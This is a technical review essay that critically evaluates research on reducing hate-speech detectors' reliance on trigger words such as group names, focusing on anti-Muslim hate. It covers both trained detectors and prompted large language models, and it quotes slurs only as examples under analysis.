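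The drop in false alarms is fairly convincing because it was measured on news articles, which were new data. Recall was measured only on posts from the sites that supplied the training data, and there is no separate score for Muslims. In the Gab detector's ranking of words by importance, "muslim" fell by 1,855 places and "islam" by 882, while "traitor", "poisoned" and "infection" rose. These are better signs of hostility than a group's name, but they are still individual words, and "infection" could also appear in a report of an illness spreading at a mosque.

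The penalty also covers only listed words, and this list contained identity terms but not accusations such as "terrorist". *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) describes a method that needs no list. It uses attention, the weights with which BERT combines information from a post's tokens. A token has higher attention entropy when it draws information from more of the other tokens. An extra term in the loss rewards high entropy for every token, which pushes BERT to use more context but doesn't ensure that it interprets that context correctly.

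### Matching the words that people highlight

Annotators can also mark the words that justify their labels, and a model can train on these "rationales". The usual source is *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 20,148 tweets and Gab posts found with word lists. Three annotators labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and named any group it targeted. They highlighted an average of five or six words in each hateful or offensive post.

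Training a model on rationales, the words annotators highlight to explain their labels, does not necessarily reduce its reliance on trigger words, because annotators may highlight those same words. The three content words that annotators highlighted most in hateful posts were a slur for Black people, a slur for Jews and "moslems", and 30% of the hateful posts contained these words.

Mathew and colleagues turned the highlights into a target for BERT's attention and trained with

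loss = label loss + 100 × mismatch between BERT's attention and the target

For normal posts, the target was equal attention to every word. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 69.8%, which could easily be chance on a test set of about 1,900 posts. The model improved more at ranking toxic posts above normal ones that mentioned the same group. Its score on this measure, an average weighted towards the worst-served groups, rose from 0.76 to 0.81. But BERT's explanations matched the human highlights slightly less well after this training, so it is unclear why the ranking improved.

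Mathew and colleagues charted separate scores for ten target groups, including Muslims, but commented only on those for Asian and Hispanic people. All the test posts came from the same collection, in which the site a post came from helps predict its label. Gab supplied 88% of the hateful posts, and Twitter supplied 74% of the normal ones. Labelling every Gab post hateful and every tweet normal would be right 57% of the time, compared with 41% for labelling everything normal. A model could therefore get much of the way to 69% accuracy by recognising each site's style.

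Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, applied a stricter version to one of BERT's 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. For hateful and offensive posts only, they added a term to the training loss equal to ten times the mean squared difference between that head's attention and the highlighted words. The overlap with the highlights, measured by F1, rose from 0.12 to 0.65. But macro-F1 on the labels stayed close to 0.68 whatever the term's weight, and the ranking score for posts about the same group stayed between 0.71 and 0.72.

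The training changed the attention far more than it changed the decisions, which is not surprising because it did not constrain the other 143 heads. One of the team's examples suggests that the method can also worsen reliance on words. In "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", ordinary BERT attended most to "you", "go" and "back". After rationale training, the attention moved to "hate" and "all". The hostility is in the first half of the sentence, but Eilertsen and colleagues present the change as an improvement because annotators had highlighted "hate" and "all".

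They also removed 335 test posts with labels they considered doubtful, which raised macro-F1 from 0.68 to 0.80. Judging by the accuracies before and after, the model had misclassified about nine in ten of those posts, so removing them was bound to raise the score. A second experiment, on 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, showed a similar pattern. In both languages, the training and test posts came from the same dataset. The fairness scores they discuss are averages over groups.

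Qureshi and colleagues cited anti-Muslim hate as the motive for their study. They trained models on HateXplain and on BullySent, a Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) dataset. They report that aligning attention or gradients with human rationales improved F1, and that the models captured "culturally specific cues for detecting implicit anti-Muslim hate". An overall F1 on HateXplain can't support the second claim, because few of the dataset's posts explicitly target Muslims and its labels don't distinguish implicit hate from explicit.

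In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) replaced highlighted words with written explanations. They had a language model explain why a post deserved its correct label and argue for each wrong label, then trained it to prefer the explanations for the correct label. With 256 examples per label, this raised the macro-F1 of a small Llama model on HateXplain from 0.58 to 0.64. Ordinary training on all the data, without explanations, reached 0.72. The method reduces the labelling needed, but it works because a model can write a plausible explanation for any label, which is a reason not to treat its explanations as evidence of how it decides. The tests again used held-out posts from the training datasets.

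### Editing the training posts

In counterfactual training, editors change a few words in a training post so that its label flips, and the detector trains on both versions. Whether this reduces the detector's reliance on a trigger word depends on which words the editors change.

In the invented dataset, "terrorist" occurred in 200 hateful posts and 20 harmless ones. An editor could write a harmless version of each of those 200 hateful posts. If the new posts keep the word, as in "Muslims condemn terrorists", it occurs in 200 hateful and 220 harmless posts, and its weight in the one-word model falls from 2.77 to 0.37. If the new posts leave the word out, as in "All Muslims are welcome", its weight rises to 3.12 because more harmless posts lack it, and the model relies on it more than before.

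Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested the method on hate speech and sexism. For hate speech, they compared a BERT model trained on original posts with one trained on an equal mix of original and edited posts. They evaluated both models on two other datasets, HateCheck and a set of real tweets containing group names or slurs.

| Test | Training | Macro-F1 | False-alarm rate | Hateful posts missed |
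|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Originals | 0.60 | 36% | 44% |
| Tweets | With edited posts | 0.65 | 43% | 24% |
| HateCheck | Originals | 0.67 | 24% | 35% |
| HateCheck | With edited posts | 0.88 | 8% | 13% |

Sen and colleagues emphasise the rise in false alarms on the tweets, which harms people who innocently mention the groups the detector was meant to protect. On that test, the model wrongly flagged about 60 more of the 865 harmless tweets but caught about 125 more of the 625 hateful ones. The share of its flags that were correct rose slightly, from 53% to 56%. The edited posts therefore improved the detector despite the additional false alarms.

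Training on edits to identity words tended to cause the most false alarms. Mixing in other edits, such as adding "not", reduced false alarms without lowering F1. On HateCheck, the model trained on edited posts correctly classified sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims" as not hateful, while the model trained without them had flagged them. Over half of the edits in the hate speech data changed emotional words, which probably helped with such sentences. The HateCheck result may overstate the method's benefit, because Vidgen worked on both HateCheck and the training data, and people wrote the posts in both for research. Sen and colleagues did not score posts about Muslims separately.

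### Moving posts closer to what they imply

Contrastive learning changes the vectors that a model produces. ImpCon, which Kim and colleagues published in 2022, pairs hateful posts with statements of what they imply, written by annotators for datasets such as Latent Hatred. For example, "Honest bloke for a Muslim" would be paired with a statement such as "Muslims are dishonest". Training pulls each pair's vectors together and pushes those of the other posts in the batch away. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) describes a later method, ConPrompt, which uses machine-written statements instead.

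Pushing every other post away is crude, since some of them may express the same idea. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* introduces a successor, ImpSH, that pushes away only one easily confused post with the opposite label. Its extra loss for each post is

max(0, distance to the implied statement − distance to the confusable post + margin)

The confusable post is the nearest one that is farther away than the implied statement, but by less than the margin. If the implied statement is at a distance of 0.3, the confusable post is at 0.4 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. The loss reaches zero once the gap between the two distances equals the margin. Harmless posts have no implied statement, so the method pairs them with copies in which some words are replaced by synonyms.

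The team trained models on Latent Hatred or SBIC, then tested them on held-out posts, on the other dataset, and on DynaHate, a collection of hard examples that people wrote with a model in the loop. This is better evidence than most because one experiment compares several methods on unfamiliar data. The table gives average macro-F1 scores, calculated from the published results. SharedCon, a 2024 method, pulls together posts with the same label and similar meaning without using implied statements.

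| Training | BERT, same dataset | BERT, other datasets | HateBERT, same dataset | HateBERT, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.807 | 0.576 | 0.803 | 0.582 |
| ImpCon | 0.809 | 0.603 | 0.811 | 0.610 |
| SharedCon | 0.811 | 0.622 | 0.808 | 0.600 |
| ImpSH | 0.812 | 0.611 | 0.804 | 0.617 |

The contrastive methods hardly changed scores when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but they added 2 to 5 points on other datasets. Synonym swaps without implied statements added less than one point, so the statements evidently carry useful information. BERT with SharedCon still lost 19 points when tested on another dataset, compared with 23 for ordinary BERT.

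Shared words still caused errors. ImpSH missed a post that called immigrants rats, and one of that post's nearest neighbours was "Rats are disgusting". The team published no scores for individual target groups, so the gain in detecting hostility to Muslims is unknown.

### Separating style from intent

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove style from the decision altogether. Their method, CADET, divides a post's representation into four parts, meant to hold the writer's motive, the target, the style (explicit or implicit) and the influence of the platform. Only the motive part reaches the classifier. Other loss terms discourage the four parts from overlapping, and one is supposed to keep the prediction stable when the style changes:

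consistency loss = (prediction from the motive − prediction from the motive after the style flip)²

As the paper defines it, this quantity is always zero, because the flip changes only the style part and leaves the motive part alone, so the two predictions are identical. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that removing the term lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.75. Either their code differs from the published formula or the results vary widely between runs. The same problem appears in another comparison, where removing the term that hides platform information lowered F1 to 0.86, but removing it together with four others lowered F1 only to 0.94.

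When trained on explicit hate, CADET averaged an F1 of 0.82 on implicit hate across four datasets. However, the training and test data came from the same dataset each time, and the comparison models' results suggest a fault in the set-up, as described earlier. CADET's lead on the tweets that GPT-4 rewrote without slurs is better evidence, but those tweets came from the same datasets too, and none of the tests gave a separate score for anti-Muslim hate. A model also seems unlikely to learn the difference between two styles when its training data contain only one.

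### Sending posts to different models

FAID, the method in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, leaves a small word-sensitive model in place but tries to use it only for posts with an obvious meaning. A router, trained on just 15 labelled examples, sends each post down one of three routes:

- **Shallow:** a small BERT model classifies posts whose intent is plain from the text.
- **Targeted:** for posts that allude to a person, place or event, a large language model writes an explanation, and a BERT model classifies the post and explanation together.
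- **Context-dependent:** for ambiguous posts, a large language model infers the missing background with the help of a guide that it has revised on ten training examples.

On SBIC, FAID reached an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4 alone and 0.81 for DuPL, a method in which language models generate arguments about possible hidden meanings. On Latent Hatred, FAID scored 0.71, GPT-4 alone 0.66 and DuPL 0.74. FAID took 1.8 seconds per SBIC post, DuPL took 6.4, and a small detector took about 0.05.

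The router's choices matched human categories for 81% of SBIC posts and 85% of Latent Hatred posts. Using the human categories instead would have raised hate-detection accuracy by less than one point, so most of the remaining errors come from the models on the three routes. The shallow route is one source of these errors. Sending its posts to the large language model instead raised accuracy from 82% to 89% on SBIC and from 64% to 71% on Latent Hatred, but took much longer.

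The shallow model also still relied on negative words. It flagged a Chinese post that admiringly called a gamer a maniac and swore for emphasis. The other methods missed hate expressed in pleasant words. FAID did not flag "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", a hateful allusion to persecution, apparently because "enjoy" suggested a harmless scene.

The good results on the targeted route call for further caution because its BERT model trains on the test posts, using labels it has predicted. This training doesn't use the correct labels, but it still adapts the model to the test set, and a platform would have to repeat it for each new batch of posts. The team evaluated FAID separately on two English and two Chinese benchmarks, and didn't test whether a version trained on one would work on another. It also gave no separate score for posts about Muslims.

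### Linking similar posts

*Explainable Identification of Hate Speech towards Islam using Graph Neural Networks* (Wasi, 2023) is an exception because its whole experiment concerns Muslims. Wasi selected the Muslim-focused posts in HateXplain and built a network in which each post is a node and a link joins two posts if the cosine similarity of their BERT vectors exceeds 0.725. A graph neural network then updates each post's vector using its neighbours' vectors before classifying the post.

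The best version had an accuracy of 0.751 and a macro-F1 of 0.747, though the text of the paper gives the accuracy as 0.741. Wasi compares this with 0.692 and 0.671 for BERT, but the comparison may not be fair. The five baseline models score almost exactly what Mathew and colleagues reported for them on the whole of HateXplain, where BERT had 0.690 and 0.674. All five would be unlikely to match those scores on a subset about one group. If the baseline scores reflect posts about every group, the gain could come from the choice of posts. Wasi used no second dataset.

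Linking similar posts could help with implicit hostility. A post containing an unfamiliar coded slur might be linked to posts that use a familiar one in the same way, and the network could learn from them. But BERT vectors also tend to be close when posts share a subject or vocabulary, so "Muslims condemn terrorists" would probably be linked to posts that call Muslims terrorists. If a detector gave that post a score of 0.4 and its four neighbours 0.9 each, a simple average of the five would raise the post's score to 0.8, and the links would spread the effect of the trigger word instead of correcting it.

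Wasi's reasoning makes this more likely. The paper recommends graph networks partly because Islamophobic posts often have "close word choices", so the method is in effect meant to exploit shared vocabulary. In its worked example, the tokens that influenced the classification included "fight" from the post and "syrian" and "donald" from its neighbours. These words seem to indicate a topic more than an attitude.

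A fair test would be to train the same classifier on the same posts with and without the links, then run both versions on minimal pairs. The version with links should get more pairs right if the links help the model use meaning. If they reproduce its reliance on words, false alarms should rise most for harmless posts linked to hateful posts containing the same trigger word.

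## Whether large language models avoid the problem

All these methods train a detector on labelled posts. A platform can instead prompt a general-purpose large language model with a definition of hate speech and a post, and ask whether the post fits the definition. A prompted model doesn't need a keyword-sampled dataset that might teach it to treat "terrorist" as a sign of hate, but it may have learned the same association elsewhere.

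### How prompting differs from training

The Reddit detectors learned the difference between hateful and harmless from fewer than 2,000 comments. A large language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and then to follow instructions. To classify a post, a user gives the model a prompt containing a definition of hate speech and the post, and the model continues the text with an answer such as "yes" or "no". The prompt does not change the model's weights, and the answer depends on both the prompt and what the model learned in training. The prompt may also include a handful of labelled examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting).

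Broad training could help large language models detect insinuation. "Nobody ever asks where the money comes from" sounds hostile only to a reader who knows the usual accusations about mosque funding, and a large model has probably processed many versions of them. Lin had to add such background from Wikipedia. Coded slurs should also be easier to detect, because the training text probably includes people using them and others complaining about them. A platform can also change its definition of hate speech by editing a paragraph, whereas Aldreabi and Blackburn had to relabel their data.

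Large language models learn from text that has its own patterns, including a great deal of writing that links Muslims with violence. Developers also train them to avoid producing offensive content, which may make the models too sensitive to offensive words. Tonneau and colleagues got only a yes-or-no answer for each tweet from GPT-5.1, not a score, so they could not use it to rank tweets for human review the way they had with trained detectors.

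### GPT-4 and coded slurs

Mustafa and colleagues, who accused the Reddit detector of relying on keywords, ran experiments on GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has long since replaced. They gathered 63,628 posts by searching for terms such as "muzrat", "mudslime", "pislam" and "Mohammedan". About 85% came from 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Researchers asked GPT-4 to score posts from 0 (no hate) to 1 (extreme hate speech toward Muslims) and briefly explain each score. They chose posts with little other abusive language, which was sensible because GPT-4 could otherwise have relied on ordinary swearing. The mean score was 0.88, and its difference from a "neutral baseline" of 0.5 was highly significant. The test statistics imply that they used only about 45 posts.

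GPT-4 evidently recognized the slurs, since it described "muzrat", "mudslime" and "muzzies" as derogatory terms for Muslims in its published explanations. This is an advantage over a word list that lacks them. But comparing its scores with 0.5 is nearly worthless, because the test included no harmless control posts. A model that scored every text 0.88 would have passed. The obvious controls are posts that report a slur, such as "Someone called my dad a mudslime at the petrol station."

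The experiment also repeats the flaw that Mustafa and colleagues criticize. They selected posts using the same words that GPT-4 then recognized, so a list of their search terms would have caught every post in the collection. They concede that GPT-4 would probably have given one post a lower score without "mudslime", since it ignored the taunting use of "Abdul" in the same sentence, but they did not test this by deleting the word.

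These slurs also do not show how a model would handle a new one. "Mudslime" and "muzrat" contain "slime" and "rat", which strongly hint at an insult even to someone who has never seen the slurs. A harder test would use a slur that came into use after the model's training data ended.

### Context or another trigger word?

One of the search terms, "Mohammedan", is an old word for Muslim and not always an insult. GPT-4 gave a score of 0.1 to "Their Mohammedan friends will give them a quick boost at the start" and 0.9 to a prediction that France would be the first country "to fall to the mohammedan wretches". Mustafa and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 relies on context, but they also say that "wretches" changed the score, so "wretches" may be another trigger word.

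The two posts differ in more than one word, so comparing them can't show whether GPT-4 relied on the insult. The second post also presents Muslims as conquerors of France, which is hostile even without the insult. GPT-4's explanation mentions both the insult and the fall of France, but a model's explanation doesn't prove what produced its score. Four invented posts would show whether the score came from the insult or from the portrayal of Muslims as conquerors.

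| | With "wretches" | Without "wretches" |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | France will fall to the Mohammedan wretches | France will fall to the Mohammedans |
| Sympathetic | The flood left the poor Mohammedan wretches homeless | The flood left the Mohammedans homeless |

A model that used context would score the top row high and the bottom row low, whereas a model that treated "wretches" as a trigger word would score the left column high and the right column low.

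The score of 0.1 may also have been correct, because the sentence about the friends expresses no obvious hostility. Mustafa and colleagues treat any post containing one of their terms as Islamophobic, so by their standard the score is a miss.

### Naming the trope

In a second experiment, GPT-4 sorted posts into five anti-Muslim tropes. The latest version of the paper gives these results.

| Trope | Precision | Recall | F1 |
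|---|---|---|---|
| Insults to Muhammad | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Attacks on Islam | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Racism | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Oppression of women | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Muslim immigrants | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

The prompt stated that the posts expressed "Islamophobic sentiments", so these scores measure whether GPT-4 chose the same category as the annotators, not whether it could detect hostility.

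Mustafa and colleagues attribute the two best results to frequent words, such as "pedophile" in insults to Muhammad and "mudslime" in attacks on Islam. They thus suspect their own model of relying on the kind of cue they object to in the Reddit detector, but they did not test this by removing the words.

Overlap between the categories may explain some of the errors. One post uses a slur about skin colour and calls for getting rid of people. It counts as hostility to immigrants, but "racism" would fit just as well.

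### False alarms on sensitive subjects

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested three older models (LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo) on implicit hate. The first two flagged too much on Latent Hatred and SBIC. Mixtral's recall on Latent Hatred exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points, depending on the prompt. The gap reveals over-flagging because

recall ÷ precision = posts flagged ÷ posts that are hateful

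A model with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 would flag 1.8 times as many posts as it should. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and, if anything, flagged slightly too few.

Zhang and colleagues blame harmless posts that combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, such as a headline about vandals targeting a black women's home. The two models were better balanced on ToxiGen, whose harmless posts seldom combine the two. This explanation is plausible, but the datasets differ in other ways, and the team did not test it by changing only the group or topic in a post.

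In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) inserted 125 group names, including "Muslims", into templates to make over 1.3 million sentences, and ran them through seven systems. These were four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), Perspective, and moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral. On positive sentences without slurs, most systems had mean hate scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation tool averaged about 0.1. A group's name alone therefore rarely made the general models rate a sentence as hateful. But sentences like "All Muslims are great people" are about the easiest harmless posts to classify, and news of a mosque bombing would be a harder test.

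The systems' scores differed much more for slurs. For positive sentences containing slurs for Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, while those of OpenAI's moderation tool ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude evidently gave high scores because of the slurs themselves, which is not necessarily wrong, since a slur can demean people even in a compliment.

GPT-5-mini, a newer model, also leaned towards false alarms. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used it to label machine-written texts that people had already labelled. It flagged 748 of the harmless texts (about 18%) as hateful and labelled 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 of 0.865 was almost identical to the 0.864 of TweetHate, a trained detector, but its precision was lower (0.82 compared with 0.89). Becker and colleagues did not test which words caused the errors.

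### Confidence that does not separate right from wrong

A platform could limit such errors by sending uncertain cases to people, but only if a model is less confident when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: they asked the model for a percentage, compared its answers across several runs, and read off the probability it gave to the answer token. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which is usually defined as

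sum over confidence bands of (share of posts in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

A low calibration error can be misleading. Suppose that a model classifies 70% of posts correctly and reports 70% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Zhang and colleagues found something close to this, with each method's confidence scores clustered in a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard.

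A better measure for this purpose is how often a model gives a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. GPT-3.5's best result was 0.96 on ToxiGen but only 0.67 on Latent Hatred. Its confidence was least useful on the harder posts, which are the ones a platform would most need help with. These models are old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

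### A comparison with antisemitism

Antisemitism detection is a useful comparison. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel, 17% of them antisemitic. Because all the tweets came from the same broad conversation, the subject alone was a poor guide to whether a tweet was antisemitic.

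The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66 on the antisemitic class. On an earlier version of the dataset it scored 0.73, slightly above the 0.70 that another team had reported for a GPT-3.5 model trained to detect antisemitism. A prompted model can therefore match one trained on labelled posts, at least when the prompted model is newer.

Patel and colleagues also read 260 tweets that all eight models had misclassified. They attributed 28% of the errors to tone, offensive language or stereotypes, and 25% to quotations and news reports. The first group contained most of the false alarms, and the second contained most of the misses.

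Some mistakes clearly show reliance on a single word. The models flagged a tweet about an actress as antisemitic because a typo had turned "likes" into a slur for Jews. They also flagged a tweet by a baseball fan who was sad to have missed a giveaway in honour of the player Kiké Hernández. These examples show that the failure occurs, but not how often, because Patel and colleagues looked only at tweets that every model got wrong. A comparable error in detecting anti-Muslim hate speech would be to flag wrestling fans for discussing a match with the Iron Sheik.

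### Hostility rewritten as reasonable argument

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026), which shares an author with the GPT-4 study of coded slurs, tested newer models on hostility expressed without the obvious words. The team had DeepSeek-V3.1 write a neutral-sounding argument for the conclusion of each of 4,745 openly hostile posts. The model then wrote two more versions, one that refers to the group indirectly and one that reads like a social media post with disclaimers and no group name. The table gives the percentage of texts flagged as hateful, and its last row gives the percentage that human checkers accepted as hostile.

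| | Original | Argument | Group indirect | Disguised post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92 | 70 | 49 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83 | 36 | 18 | 25 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97 | 74 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79 | 49 | 29 | 11 |
| Three trained detectors, average | 57 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Human checkers | – | 85 | 76 | 64 |

The general models caught far more of the rewritten hostility than the trained detectors did, but they still missed much of it. Part of the drop in detection from the originals to the rewritten arguments comes from how Su and colleagues chose the texts. They kept an original only if a majority of 11 detectors flagged it, and they screened the rewritten arguments with two other detectors to remove explicit hate. This made the originals unusually easy to detect and the arguments unusually hard.

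Some of the rewritten texts may also have lost their hostility. In one original, the writer threatens to burn a Muslim woman's headscarf. The argument made from it is that public institutions often ban religious clothing and that secular states have rejected the headscarf. Many people would read that as a debatable claim about law rather than an attack on Muslims. If only 64% of the rewritten texts are hostile, GPT-5-mini's true recall on them could be from 22% to 78%, depending on which ones it flagged.

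Su and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with the unstated premise added to the prompt, and the share of disguised posts it flagged rose from 23% to 92%. They conclude that models fail mainly by missing a step in the reasoning. But the premise can be as blunt as saying that the group harms the community, so adding it makes implicit hostility overt. The result confirms that overt hostility is easy to flag, but it can't show whether a model that inferred premises itself would avoid flagging harmless posts.

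### Different prompts and different models

Prompts matter more in some studies than in others. Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences and found that each general model gave nearly the same answers across prompts (agreement above 0.9, where 1 is perfect). Patel and colleagues found larger effects. Telling models to look for sarcasm, quotation and the author's stance raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.13 compared with simply telling them to think step by step. Fasching and Lelkes used template sentences, most of them blatantly hateful, and the prompt's wording probably matters more for ambiguous posts by real people.

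Giving a model a fuller definition doesn't always help. Patel and colleagues used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, and adding its official examples improved most models but made Llama 8B and Mistral 24B worse. Some models also failed to give usable answers, including Gemma 12B, which failed on 15% of posts. For anti-Muslim hate, researchers could run a model on the Reddit comments under each of Aldreabi and Blackburn's two definitions and check whether its flags fall by about half, as the labels did.

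Giving a model a persona can also change its decisions. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that labels varied with both the model and the personality type in the prompt. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B became more sensitive to hate against their persona's own political side, whether left or right.

*Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that signs of a speaker's ethnicity could change the label a model assigned, though larger models were more robust. Such a change isn't always an error, because a Muslim who repeats an insult may be describing abuse.

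Different models can judge the same text differently even when the prompt stays the same. The seven systems Fasching and Lelkes tested gave hateful sentences about Christians average scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.97. The score at which a general model switched from "safe" to "flag" also differed between groups. *xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that prompted models share no single, stable notion of hate speech. A platform that changes its model supplier may therefore unintentionally change what it treats as hate speech.

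*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) provides the newest evidence specifically about Muslims. It tested six frontier models on 1,200 prompts, some of which simulated decisions about content moderation, loans, refugee claims and hiring. The models' decisions differed by 9 to 22 percentage points between matched Muslim and non-Muslim cases with identical evidence. Step-by-step reasoning strengthened associations between Muslims and violence by 12–34% compared with direct answers, and supplying news about recent conflicts increased bias by 18–27%.

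This suggests that a model can treat "Muslim" as a warning sign without training on a hate speech dataset. It also complicates the advice to give a model more context, since news retrieved after an attack could make its decisions less fair. But the range of 9 to 22 points covers all four kinds of decision, so it doesn't measure how often the models wrongly flag posts about Muslims.

### Benchmarks that models may have seen

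Test posts can also leak into the training data of large models, because developers train these models on web text and many hate speech benchmarks are freely available online. Su and colleagues' results are consistent with such leakage. Their last column adds harmless texts that they generated in the same way as the hostile arguments.

| Accuracy | HateCheck | Latent Hatred | SoftHateBench |
|---|---|---|---|
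| GPT-5-mini | 95% | 81% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 77% | 55% |

SoftHateBench is the newest and most difficult of the three, and its difficulty alone could explain the pattern. People agreed with its intended labels only 86% of the time in a balanced sample. Su and colleagues did not test whether the models had seen the older posts.

Researchers could test this by rewording the old test posts without changing their meaning or difficulty, and seeing whether accuracy falls. They could also collect posts about an event that took place after a model's training data ended. Those posts might contain new coded slurs, which the model would have to work out from context.
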